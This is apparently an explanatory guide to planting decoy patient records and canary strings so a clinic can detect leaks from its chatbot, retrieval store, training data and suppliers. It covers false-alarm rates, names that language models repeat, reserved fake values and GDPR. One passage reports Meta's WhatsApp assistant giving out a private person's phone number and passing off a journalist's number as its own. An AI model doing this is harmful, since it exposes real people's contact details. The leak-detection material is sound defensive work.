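A long random marker almost never matches unrelated text, but most of the alarms a clinic gets from its decoys may still be false. The open-source tool *Canari* plants fake keys, email addresses and card numbers in prompts and retrieved documents, then searches the model's answers for them. According to its project page, it raises alarms "with zero false positives, because the token exists nowhere legitimate", and its sample alert labels a single match a confirmed attack.

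But the marker may exist somewhere else. It may be short enough to turn up by chance, it may be a name that language models often invent, or someone may have copied it from where the clinic planted it. An ordinary question can also retrieve the decoy, which puts the marker in an answer even though nobody is stealing anything.

### Matches by chance

Suppose a clinic draws the numbers of D decoys at random from |R| possible values, and its monitor reads N unrelated numbers in the same format. Each decoy has a 1 in |R| chance of matching each of those numbers, so

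expected matches = D × N / |R|

If a clinic compares 100 random nine-digit decoys with a million unrelated nine-digit numbers, the expected number of accidental matches is 100 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.1. The chance of at least one is about 9.5 per cent, which may be tolerable for a year of a chatbot's answers. If the clinic searches the open web and checks a billion such numbers, it should expect about 100 accidental matches.

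The table gives the expected number of matches between 100 decoys and a million unrelated values of the same kind. A hexadecimal character is one of 16 symbols, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f.

| Marker | Possible values | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine-digit number | 1 billion | 0.1 |
| 8 hexadecimal characters | 4.3 billion | 0.023 |
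| Nine-digit number and birth date in one record | 29 trillion | 0.0000034 |
| 16 hexadecimal characters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

Using 16 characters instead of 8 takes almost no extra effort and makes accidental matches 4.3 billion times rarer. The sample key on Canari's page ends in only eight characters, but the tool's name just before them makes an accidental match much less likely. The name also makes the key easy for an intruder to recognise.

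The formula assumes that all possible values are equally common, which is rarely true in practice. If only a tenth of the nine-digit numbers are in use, and the clinic draws its decoys from the same tenth to make them look real, the expected number of matches rises from 0.1 to 1. Similarly, if the first six digits of a 16-digit card number identify the bank and the last is a check digit, only nine digits are free, the same number as in a nine-digit patient number.

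A loose search rule can also cause false alarms, even with a good marker. A 16-digit number contains eight stretches of nine digits, so a monitor that accepts matches inside longer numbers has eight chances of a false match in each one. Allowing one wrong digit is worse, because 81 other nine-digit numbers differ from the marker in exactly one digit. The expected number of matches then rises from 0.1 to 8.2.

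Maren's patient number can't be much longer than the real ones without looking odd, so the clinic should require a second field, such as birth date, to match. If patients' birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, an unrelated record has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of sharing hers. Requiring both fields to match cuts the expected number of matches from 0.1 to about 0.000003.

Both fields have to match in the same record. Among a million unrelated records, the birth dates of 100 decoys will match about 3,400 times, so finding a decoy's number in one file and its birth date in another is hardly better evidence than finding the number alone. The fields also have to be independent. An email address built from Maren's name, for example, adds little to the name. Requiring two fields will also miss some leaks. If 90 per cent of stolen records keep the number and 70 per cent keep the date, independently,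 the rule catches only 63 per cent of the leaked decoys.

### Names that language models repeat

A clinic that needs 50 invented patients will probably ask a language model to write them, and the model may give several of them the same name. It may also choose names that other models have given to people invented for other users.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used simple prompts such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. Three of those words were the names Elias (in 26.5 per cent of the stories), Mara (16.7 per cent) and Elara (13.1 per cent).

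The name Elias was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels by human writers. Hamilton and Mimno did not find enough examples in training data to explain this difference. One of the models has public training data, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later stages of training contained any of the 11 words.

If the clinic names a decoy Elias, a chatbot that makes up an example patient may use the same name without having seen the decoy. The name is also a weak second field to match on when the monitor searches text written by models. If a quarter of the unrelated records contain an Elias, requiring the name removes only three-quarters of the accidental matches, while requiring a birth date removes nearly all of them.

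Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name i belongs to cᵢ of the N characters, then

chance of a shared name = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

In one study, 20 models wrote 44,782 stories in four languages, with and without several methods for reducing repetition. Without those methods, the chance that two characters shared a name averaged 7.3 per cent. Fifty decoy patients make 1,225 pairs, so if a model named patients as it names characters, about 89 pairs would share a name. Adding surnames would lower that figure, because most of the characters had only a first name.

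Asking the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. This cut the chance of a shared name to about 1.6 per cent, but nearly nine-tenths of the remaining repetition came from other names that the models began to overuse. Google's Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid overused phrases used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. A clinic that checks its decoys against a list of overused names would miss these replacements.

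The ban also made the names less realistic. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US records fell from 52 to 20 per cent. Unusual names are less likely to match a real patient but may help a thief pick out the decoys.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success with a program that counts how often the model has used each name. The model writes the story with gaps for the names and suggests five sets of names to fill them, and the program avoids sets containing names used too often. The chance that two decoys shared a name fell to 0.4 per cent, or about five pairs among 50 decoys.

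In a smaller test with surnames, described in *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each description. All 100 software developers were called Marcus Chen. All 100 women living in York were called Eleanor, and half of them were Eleanor Hartley. The names varied more when the description was just "the protagonist", and the most common one came up 11 times.

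Voss had noticed earlier that Claude kept suggesting the surname Voss, and at first suspected that the model had access to the user's name. A web search showed that other people were often getting "Voss" too. In the test, 40 of the 100 spaceship pilots had that surname. A clinic could also wrongly suspect a leak if it found a decoy's name in a model's output and didn't check how often the model produces that name for other users.

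These three studies used prompts for fictional characters, and prompts for patient records may produce different names. The clinic could have its own model generate a few hundred patient records and count the repeated names, but it is safer to assume that a name written by a language model is a poor marker.

Drawing names from ordinary lists avoids the repetition, but chance matches become possible again. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods for a collection of fictional film actors and directors, using samples of 50 people in each of five languages. Between 42 and 82 per cent of the names were unique when the model chose them, depending on the language, and all were unique when they came from Faker, a program that generates realistic personal details.

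A name can be unique among 50 decoys and still be common in the world. One of the people in *FAME* is called Monica Hughes, a name that real people may well have. Suppose a program combines 1,000 ordinary first names with 1,000 ordinary surnames to make a million full names. By the formula above, 100 decoys and a million unrelated people named from the same lists would produce about 100 matches, and more if some of the names are especially common. These matches might harm the real people involved, and they would give the clinic far too many false alarms. The clinic should use Maren's name to make her record look real, but search for her number.

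### When an honest question fetches a decoy

Even a marker that appears only in the decoy record can show up in a legitimate answer. If a nurse asks the clinic's chatbot which patients have food allergies, Maren's quince allergy belongs in the answer, because the application treats her record like any other patient's.

Legitimate searches can retrieve decoys many times. Suppose the store holds 10,000 records, including 50 decoys, and each question retrieves five records. If the search returns all records equally often, each question has about a 2.5 per cent chance of retrieving at least one decoy, so this would happen about 2,500 times in 100,000 ordinary questions. If decoys are easy enough to find that they can reveal copying, legitimate searches will find them too.

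Inspecting the answer more closely may not help. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* explains that a legitimate answer and a leak can draw on the same passage and have the same meaning, but differ in what the user intends. CanaryRAG, the defence in that paper, avoids the problem by using random strings, but a normal answer may well include an invented patient's details.

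CanaryRAG can still raise an alarm about an honest request for exact wording. The CanaryRAG paper sets this case aside, arguing that word-for-word quotations usually come from public texts, such as laws, that need no protection. But a doctor in a clinic may have a good reason to ask for the exact text of a referral letter, and the alarm would then correctly detect copying that the doctor was entitled to request.

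Some tasks need the planted values. Lee and colleagues included tasks that could not be completed without a patient's identifiers, as well as clinical questions that did not need them. In one experiment, they collected 5,188 proposed calls from the model DeepSeek V4 Pro to the tools that returned the identifiers. Of these, 3,832 were for tasks that required the identifiers, so an alarm on every call would have been false 74 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the mix of tasks, and the share in a real clinic would be different.

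Lee and colleagues then had the model check each proposed call against a rule about which tasks need identifiers. The check rejected all but 12 of the 1,356 unnecessary calls and wrongly rejected 48 of the necessary ones. If the clinic raised an alarm only when the check rejected a call, about 3 per cent of the alarms would be false. That figure is a best case, because the researchers gave the model the same rule they had used to label the tasks.

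A decoy patient should be easier to monitor than Lee and colleagues' synthetic patients, because staff have no reason to look her up by name. The clinic can avoid many other legitimate retrievals of the decoy by limiting the application's searches to the record of the patient under discussion. Where staff need to search across patients, the clinic can log every retrieval of a decoy but raise an immediate alarm only if the decoy's number appears in an answer. It should also expect backups and other routine jobs that read the whole store to retrieve every decoy.

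### When someone has copied the marker

BIG-bench is a large collection of tests for language models. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), each of its tasks includes a canary string so that people can detect whether a model trained on the tests. Developers were also supposed to search for the string and leave any document containing it out of their training data. The string is much too long for a model to produce by chance, so if a model can write it without looking it up, the model's training data almost certainly contained it.

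*Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) gives the usual interpretation that a canary string in a model's output strongly indicates memorised training data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably produce the BIG-bench string, and the post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* draws the stronger conclusion from this that Google probably trained the model on a broad range of test data.

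A model can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string without having trained on BIG-bench itself, because people have copied the string elsewhere. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many creators of other tests included it in their own canaries, and it also appeared in blog posts about evaluating AI. At least five models have reproduced the string, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

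Google's explanation for Gemini is also consistent with innocent copying. Dave Orr confirmed that Google doesn't use canary strings to filter its training data. A reply to the post from someone with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that Google instead removes text that contains the test questions, whether or not the string is there. If this filtering works, a blog post that quotes the string but none of the questions would stay in the training data, and Gemini could reproduce the string without having been trained on the tests. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that developers should also filter by the string, because a search for known questions will miss tests that nobody thought to include.

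*Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports better evidence of training on the tests. GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before its training as an assistant, reproduced the string and large parts of the code for four of the 19 tasks researchers tried. A blog post that mentioned the string probably wouldn't contain all that code.

The people who make a canary sometimes publish it themselves, which can cause a false alarm. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, has a canary in every question. Its paper prints the canary in full, with a request that developers leave documents containing it out of their training data. A model trained on the paper could therefore learn the canary without seeing any of the 1,200 questions in the hidden test set. The paper publishes only a cryptographic hash of those questions, a short code that lets the researchers prove later what the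 questions were without revealing them now. A clinic could likewise publish a hash of its markers.

Maren's number could spread through the clinic by accident. An employee might paste it into an incident report, and the application might later add that report to the retrieval store. Canari can send its alerts to Slack, a workplace messaging service. If those alerts quote the marker and the chatbot can search Slack, one alarm could cause others. Typing the number into a public search engine also gives another company a copy.

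Staff should therefore refer to each decoy by a code name and keep the list of markers where the chatbot can't search it. If a marker gets into another document, the clinic should replace it, and Canari has a command for this.

### Why most alarms can be false

In tests on harmless questions, CanaryRAG's false positive rate was 0.13 per cent on the medical system and 0.08 and 0.15 per cent on the other two. Accidental matches with its random strings are too unlikely to explain these rates. More probably, the first model copied a marker into its answer, or the second, hidden model failed to reproduce enough of the markers.

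A rate of 0.13 per cent sounds negligible, but attacks may be much rarer than harmless questions. Suppose the clinic's chatbot receives 100,000 queries and ten of them are attacks. With CanaryRAG's detection rate of 99.2 per cent for ordinary attacks,

true alarms = 10 × 0.992 ≈ 10

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.0013 ≈ 130

Only about 10 of the 140 alarms, or 7 per cent, are real. If each alarm takes a quarter of an hour to investigate, the clinic spends 35 hours finding ten attacks. The share of real alarms depends heavily on how common attacks are:

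| Attacks per 100,000 queries | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 130 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 130 | 7% |
| 100 | 99 | 130 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 992 | 129 | 89% |

With ten attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real. If n harmless questions produce no false alarms, the clinic can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is as low as 1 in 10,000, it would therefore need to test about 30,000 harmless questions without a false alarm. The CanaryRAG paper does not give the number of harmless questions behind its figure of 0.13 per cent.

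They do propose a way to live with the false alarms, which is to block a user only after several alarms. If a harmless question has probability p of raising an alarm, the chance that an innocent user raises at least k alarms in W questions is

P(X ≥ k) = the sum, for i from k to W, of C(W, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᵂ⁻ⁱ

where C(W, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of W. Suppose the 100,000 queries come from 1,000 users who ask 100 questions each. With p = 0.0013, blocking users after one alarm would block about 122 innocent people. Waiting for three alarms would block 0.3 on average. Someone copying the store needs many queries and would soon reach three.

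This calculation assumes that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely for the same user, but people repeat requests. If a doctor's usual request for the exact text of a letter raises an alarm every time, the doctor will be blocked on the third letter.

The rule also works badly for decoys that honest questions often fetch. In the example above, where 2.5 per cent of ordinary questions fetch a decoy, about 45 per cent of honest users would fetch decoys at least three times in 100 questions. Raising the limit to ten would reduce that to about 1 in 5,000. But someone who copies 20 per cent of the store would take ten of the 50 decoys on average, and would have a 44 per cent chance of staying below the limit. The clinic needs to measure how often honest users fetch decoys before it chooses a limit.

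### Control records that nobody plants

The clinic can measure some kinds of false alarm with control records, which it makes like the decoys but never plants. For example, it could invent 200 patients, plant 100 chosen at random, and keep the rest only on its private list. The monitor then searches for all 200. Since the controls were never in the prompt, the store or the training data, any match with a control must have another cause, and the share of controls that match estimates the background rate.

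Suppose the monitor finds the names of six planted patients and five controls on the open web. The six matches are then no evidence of a leak, because names of this kind evidently turn up about 5 per cent of the time anyway. If it finds six planted patients and no controls, the result is harder to explain by chance. With k planted records, m controls and h matches in all, the chance that every match falls on a planted record by luck is

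C(k, h) / C(k + m, h)

For k = 100, m = 100 and h = 6, that is about 1.4 per cent. With 900 controls instead of 100, it falls to about one in a million. Adding controls has very little downside, because they take up no space in the store and nobody can retrieve them by accident.

As in the rank test for memorisation, the guarantee comes from the random draw, so the clinic must invent all the patients before it randomly chooses which ones to plant. If it plants the most realistic ones and keeps the odd ones as controls, the planted names may turn up more often simply because they are more ordinary. It must also search for both groups in the same places, over the same period and with the same rules.

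Controls can't measure honest retrieval, because they aren't in the store and so can't come up in a search. The clinic can measure it by running a large set of ordinary questions and counting how often they fetch a decoy. Controls also can't reveal that an employee has pasted a planted number into a report. But they can reveal a leak of the clinic's private list of controls. If a control's 16-character code turns up on a forum, it must have come from that list, because a chance match is implausible and the code is recorded nowhere else.

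## How do you make records that match no real person and show where the leak was?

A good decoy record combines contact details that cannot belong to a stranger with a long random value that the clinic has used in only one place. The contact details protect real people, and the random value shows which copy leaked. A single value rarely does both, because numbers officially reserved for fiction are scarce or easy to recognise, and a random number in a realistic format may belong to someone.

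### When an invented number has an owner

In 2025, a user in the UK asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private person's phone number, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). Futurism reports that the assistant also gave out the number of Rob Price, a Business Insider journalist, as its own. Strangers from several countries added him to a group chat and asked him questions in Spanish.

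A carelessly made decoy record could do the same damage, although neither number came from one. If the clinic gives Maren a random mobile number, a nurse who rings to confirm her blood test may discuss it with whoever answers. If a thief sells the file, fraudsters may ring that person too.

Labelling a value as fake doesn't reliably stop people from using it as real. In 1938, a wallet manufacturer in New York State put a sample Social Security card in each wallet to show that a real one would fit. The US government records each person's earnings under a nine-digit Social Security number, and the one on the sample card belonged to Hilda Schrader Whitcher, a secretary at the company. The card was half the normal size, printed in red and marked "specimen". Even so, 5,755 people were using her number in 1943, and more than 40,000 reported it as their own over the years, according to the Social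 Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*. The agency cancelled the number and gave Whitcher a new one, but 12 people were still using the old one in 1977.

People can also mistake a made-up number for their own. The agency's predecessor printed one on the cover of a 1940 pamphlet, and in 1962 a woman in Utah insisted it was hers and showed the pamphlet as proof. A decoy is more likely to mislead people than either of these cards because it has to look real and carries no label.

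### Values set aside for fiction and testing

Several official bodies reserve certain values and keep them out of ordinary use. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends 20 ranges of 1,000 phone numbers for television and radio drama, including the mobile numbers from 07700 900000 to 07700 900999. It withholds them from phone companies because viewers might ring a number they see on screen. What to Watch's *Thousands of Who fans try to phone the Doctor* repeats a newspaper's report that more than 2,500 people tried a number shown in *Doctor Who* and reached only a recorded message.

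North America has far fewer such numbers. The numbers 555-0100 to 555-0199 are still reserved for entertainment and advertising, according to *555 Line Numbers* from NANPA, which administers the region's phone numbers. CNAC's *555 Line Numbers* lists the same hundred for Canada. Other 555 numbers are a worse choice because 555-1212, for example, reaches directory assistance.

For email addresses, *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) reserves the endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, along with example.com, example.net and example.org. Eastlake and Panitz worried that test software would get out of the laboratory and start contacting real sites, as a decoy may get out of the clinic. IANA, which manages the internet's top-level names, confirms that nobody can register the example domains.

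Payment companies publish card numbers for testing. Mastercard's *Test Card Numbers* says they are for simulating payments without real cardholders' data. Astrada's *Test Cards & Sandbox Testing* says that a test card is declined as invalid on an ordinary live account. A thief who tries to spend with one therefore shouldn't be charging a stranger.

Social Security numbers need more care. According to the Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, no valid number begins with 000, 666 or 9, has 00 in the fourth and fifth places, or ends in 0000. But if a clinic makes up a number beginning with 9, it could still match a real person's taxpayer number. The IRS, the US tax authority, issues numbers that begin with 9 and have the same format to people who have to file a tax return but can't get a Social Security number.

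In numbers that begin with 9, the fourth and fifth digits show which ones the IRS uses. The IRS's *Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) Valid Range Clarification* (2015) lists 70 to 88, 90 to 92 and 94 to 99 for ITINs. TaxSlayer Pro's *Valid ITIN Number Range*, a help page for tax software, adds 50 to 65. It also lists 93 for children whose adoption is pending and 21 other pairs for the IRS's internal numbers. That leaves only 34 of the 100 possible pairs, and the IRS could start using those as well. The clinic should avoid the 900s altogether, which still leaves about 11 million never-issued numbers.

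| Detail | Values set aside | How many | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK phone number | 20 ranges | 20,000, of which 1,000 are mobile | Scriptwriters and testers use the same ones |
| North American phone number | 555-0100 to 555-0199 | 100 | Many people recognise them from films |
| Email address | Any name at example.com and similar domains | Practically unlimited | Obvious, and the clinic can't receive the mail |
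| Payment card | Published test numbers | Short lists | The same numbers appear in many manuals |
| Social Security number | Starting 000 or 666, or with 00 or 0000 in the places above | About 11 million | A simple format check exposes them |

### Safe or distinctive?

A reserved phone number is poor evidence of where a leak came from, because it may already appear elsewhere. Stokel-Walker notes in *The 20,000 fake phone numbers* that *Doctor Who* fans know 07700 900461 as the Doctor's direct line. If the clinic gave Maren that number and searched the web for it, most of the results would be about *Doctor Who*. Test card numbers are even worse evidence, because different payment companies publish the same ones. Visa's *Test Payment Details* and Priority Commerce's *Card Test Data* list the same test numbers for Mastercard and American Express.

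Reserved values also help a thief remove the decoys. Ofcom's *Telecoms numbering* offers its protected ranges, including the drama numbers, as a spreadsheet so that phone companies can block calls that falsely appear to come from them, but a thief can download it too. There are enough never-issued Social Security numbers to give every decoy its own, but software already looks for them. TaxAct's *SSN*, another help page for tax software, says that a number with zeros in the fourth and fifth places counts as a test number and that a tax return that uses it will be rejected.

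A random number may belong to a real person. If half the numbers in a range are in use, each random number has an even chance of belonging to someone, and the chance of at least one match among ten decoys is 99.9 per cent. Savelli and colleagues used random generators to give their fictional actors phone numbers and street addresses. This prevents repetition but can't show that a number is unused.

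The clinic can avoid much of the conflict by using values that it controls. It can set aside a block of its own patient numbers and never assign them to real patients. It can also register an internet domain and give every decoy a different address there. Both kinds of value look ordinary, and no stranger will hold one of the addresses as long as the clinic keeps paying for the domain. Another organisation may use the same nine-digit patient number, so the clinic still needs a second, longer value to search for.

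Maren's improved record might therefore have a patient number from the withdrawn block, an email address at the clinic's spare domain, and a street that isn't in the postal service's database. The clinic could use a drama number for her phone or leave the field blank, as it is in some real records. It should include a Social Security or card number only if the real records do. The marker is a laboratory sample reference of 16 random hexadecimal characters, which looks natural only if real patients' records contain similar references.

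The distinctive value can be a made-up word instead. Zhao and colleagues planted made-up medicine names, which survived a privacy filter that might well have deleted a sample reference. But a nurse or a model may mistake a made-up medicine for a real one, so this approach is better for a test model than for a working patient file.

If the clinic wants a long case history for Maren, it should choose the details first and let a language model write only the text around them. Savelli and colleagues did this to avoid repeated names and places. They also required each address, phone number and email address to appear word for word in the answers of their question-and-answer set. The clinic likewise needs to check that its markers appear word for word in its case histories.

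### A different record for every place

In the opening example, Maren appeared in the prompt, the store and the training data, with a different patient number in each. The clinic can trace a leak this way only if the number leaks. If an answer mentions just her quince allergy, the clinic can't tell which copy it came from. A full deployment should therefore use a different invented person in each place.

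Suppose the clinic now also runs its chatbot for two smaller practices, Harbour Road and Mill Lane, each with its own retrieval store. It sends some text to an outside company that supplies the language model, and sends patient files to a billing company. It might plant the following records:

| Place | What the clinic plants | Where it looks for a leak | When it replaces the records |
|---|---|---|---|
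| System prompt | Maren's example note, with a new code for each conversation | The chatbot's answers | Whenever the prompt changes |
| Harbour Road's store | 50 invented patients | Retrieval logs, answers and files for sale | Adds ten each quarter |
| Mill Lane's store | 50 other invented patients | The same places | Adds ten each quarter |
| Training data | 100 invented patients, with 100 more held back | The rank test on the finished model | Before each training run |
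| Model supplier | Five invented patients in messages sent only there | The web and the supplier's later models | When the contract is renewed |
| Billing company | Five invented patients in each file | The decoys' inboxes, the web and files for sale | With every file |

The two practices' decoys also let the clinic test whether one practice can fetch the other's records.

Decoys in messages sent to the supplier can help check whether it is keeping to its contract. FINOS advises firms to get a written promise that the supplier will not train on their inputs, and to make sure that it keeps no logs unless both sides have agreed otherwise. If an invented patient from those messages turns up in the supplier's next model, the supplier has probably broken its promise not to train on them. But a handful of messages may leave no detectable trace in a large model, so the test is much less reliable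 for confirming that the supplier kept its promise.

The clinic needs a register of its decoys. Each entry should give the decoy's details, the one place it belongs, the dates when the clinic planted and withdrew it, and the set from which the clinic drew any random value. It should also list everywhere else the decoy is stored, such as backups and the outgoing folder that holds the billing company's files. Without that list, the clinic might blame the billing company for a theft from its own server.

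Anyone who steals the register can remove every decoy, so few people should have access to it. Instead of the full list, the output monitor can store a cryptographic hash of each 16-character marker. It can then hash every 16-character stretch of an answer and check for matches against the stored hashes. Someone who breaks into the monitor would find no readable markers.

### Leaking a decoy on purpose

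A clinic that has never seen an alarm doesn't know whether the alarm works. It can find out by leaking a decoy itself:

1. It makes a few spare decoys for the exercise and adds them to the register like the others.
2. A tester gets one out of the chatbot, puts another in a file on a private page that the web monitor is supposed to search, and sends an email to a third.
3. The clinic records which alarms go off, how long they take and who receives them.
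4. Someone who doesn't know the answer uses the register to work out where each decoy came from.
5. The clinic withdraws the spare decoys, because the exercise has exposed them.

The fourth step is easy to leave out, but an alarm is of little use if an outdated register points to the wrong practice. The clinic should repeat the exercise after changing the model, the privacy filter or the log format, since any of these changes could stop the monitor from detecting a marker. The test file should contain no real patient records.

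Replacement dates can also show when a theft happened. Suppose a file for sale contains Harbour Road's original 50 decoys and the ten added in April, but none of the ten added in July. If the thief took the whole store, they copied it between April and July. The date is less certain if they took only part of it, because a thief who took a random 20 per cent of the records in August would still have about an 11 per cent chance of missing all ten July decoys.

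Withdrawing a decoy removes it only from the clinic's own systems, so the clinic should keep searching for it afterwards. A stolen file may surface years later, and a model keeps whatever it memorised from an old training set.

### Which supplier leaked the file?

Real records can't identify the source of a leak if several suppliers had the same ones. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina (2011), in *Data Leakage Detection*, analysed this problem for an owner who hands out overlapping sets of data and later finds some of it in the wrong place. They estimated the probability that a given recipient leaked data as

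P(guilty) = 1 − the product of (1 − (1 − p)/n) over all the leaked records the recipient had

Here n is the number of recipients who had a particular record, and p is the chance that whoever published it could have obtained it without any of them.

Suppose four real patients' records appear online. The billing company and a transcription company both had all four, and p is 0.5. Each record contributes a factor of 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, so the probability of guilt is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent, for both companies, and the clinic can't tell which one to suspect.

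To remedy this, Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina added "fake objects", invented records that differ for each recipient. If a fifth leaked record is a decoy that only the billing company had, n is 1, and if nobody could have guessed it, p is practically 0. The factor for that record is close to 0, so the billing company's probability of guilt rises to nearly 100 per cent.

The transcription company's probability stays at 68 per cent, which seems too high. The formula treats the source of each record as independent, although a single file stolen from the billing company would explain all five. It also leaves out the clinic, which had every record. The gap between the two companies' probabilities is more useful than either figure.

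A clinic with many suppliers can avoid blaming the wrong one by giving each its own decoys, and inventing extra patients takes little effort. Giving each supplier a different combination of shared decoys would require fewer decoys, since four have 15 possible combinations, enough for 15 suppliers. But if the billing company has decoys 1 and 2 and the transcription company has only decoy 1, a partial leak from the billing company may contain only decoy 1, and the clinic would trace it to the transcription company.

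Suppliers who compare their files could still find records that only one of them has. Some will be decoys, and others will belong to real patients whom only one supplier serves. The clinic can make the comparison less useful by including in each file plenty of real patients who aren't in the others.

### An inbox for every decoy

A web search finds a stolen record only if someone publishes it. A working email address in the record can reveal the theft even if no one publishes it, because the thief or a buyer may write to that address. This is the main reason to use a domain the clinic owns instead of example.com.

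DeBlasio, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Tripwire*, used monitored email accounts to detect break-ins at other people's websites. A program registered invented users on more than 2,300 sites, giving each user a separate email account with the same password as the site account. The researchers then watched for logins to the email accounts. Since they had used each address and password on only one site, a login meant that the site had probably lost its users' passwords.

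They detected break-ins at 19 sites, or about 0.8 per cent, including one with more than 45 million active customers. To rule out a break-in at the email provider, they also kept more than 100,000 email accounts that they never used anywhere, and nobody logged in to any of them. The 19 is a minimum, because the method misses a thief who never tries the stolen password on the email account.

They also used passwords of different strengths on some sites, which helped show how a leak had happened. Websites are supposed to store passwords in a scrambled form. A thief can recover simple passwords from this form by guessing, but not long random ones. A login with a long random password therefore suggested that the site had stored its passwords in readable form.

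A patient record doesn't normally contain a password, so the clinic would watch for incoming mail instead. Mail is weaker evidence than a login because spammers send messages to guessed addresses. An address such as maren@ followed by the clinic's spare domain will probably get spam eventually. Adding a few random characters makes the address much harder to guess, and the clinic can monitor unused addresses at the same domain to measure how much spam arrives anyway.

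The clinic also has to keep its own systems from sending messages to the decoys. One automatic appointment reminder to all 50 would set off 50 false alarms.

### When staff and software believe the record

Adding 50 decoys to 10,000 real patients raises the total by only 0.5 per cent, but it can distort smaller counts much more. If all 50 decoys have a food allergy and 200 real patients do, a report will show 250, which is 25 per cent too many. A single decoy with a rare disease could double the number of cases.

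The clinic can keep a list of the decoy records outside the patient file and use it to remove them when it produces a report. Marking the records as fake in the file would also work, but it would tell a thief which ones to delete. The clinic also needs to stop decoys from reaching insurers as claims or public health agencies as cases, because those recipients don't have the list.

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina thought that adding fake medical records might be acceptable where altering real ones would not, because no patient matches a fake record and so nobody will receive treatment based on it. This is mostly right, but it assumes that the records stay separate. Many health systems use software that finds and merges duplicate records. If a real patient shares Maren's name and birth date, the software might add Maren's fake quince allergy to that patient's record. The clinic should check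 each decoy against its real patients before planting it, and exclude the decoys from automatic merging.

Staff may also waste time on a patient who doesn't exist. Maren could take up an appointment slot, or a nurse might keep ringing her about an overdue test. If her number is a drama number, the nurse gets a recorded message and discloses nothing. The clinic can prevent most of this by keeping decoys out of the booking and reminder systems. A few senior staff should be able to confirm quickly that a patient is invented, in case someone becomes worried about her.

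A model trained on decoys may learn false facts from them. If 20 invented patients take a made-up medicine for high blood pressure, the model may suggest that medicine to a doctor. Random reference codes are safer because they contain no medical claims. If the clinic needs a made-up medicine to test what a privacy filter misses, it can train a separate copy of the model and never let staff use that copy.

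### If the invented patient turns out to exist

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which UK law largely follows, covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it doesn't cover a record about nobody. If some of Maren's details match a real person, whether the GDPR applies depends on whether the record relates to that person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a candidate's exam answers, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them.

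A shared name would rarely be enough to make a decoy record a real person's personal data if the birth date and address are different. A working phone number is more serious, because it can identify its owner, and calls about Maren's blood test would affect that person. The record is then arguably the owner's personal data, even though the clinic never meant to describe anyone real. No court seems to have decided this for a decoy record.

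A decoy that matches a real person can be personal data even though it is false, because the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The GDPR also requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and it has stricter rules for health data. The sensible course is for the clinic to withdraw a matching decoy at once, delete the copies, ask suppliers to do the same, and record the match in the register. Deleting the record from a trained model is much harder, so the check for real matches has to come before training.

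If only a decoy leaks, no patient's data has leaked. If real records leaked too, the clinic generally has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The register should name the person who decides whether to notify.

The alarms create personal data too. A log entry showing that an employee opened Maren's file is information about that employee. The clinic has to tell staff that it monitors access to patient records, but it can do so without revealing which patients are invented.
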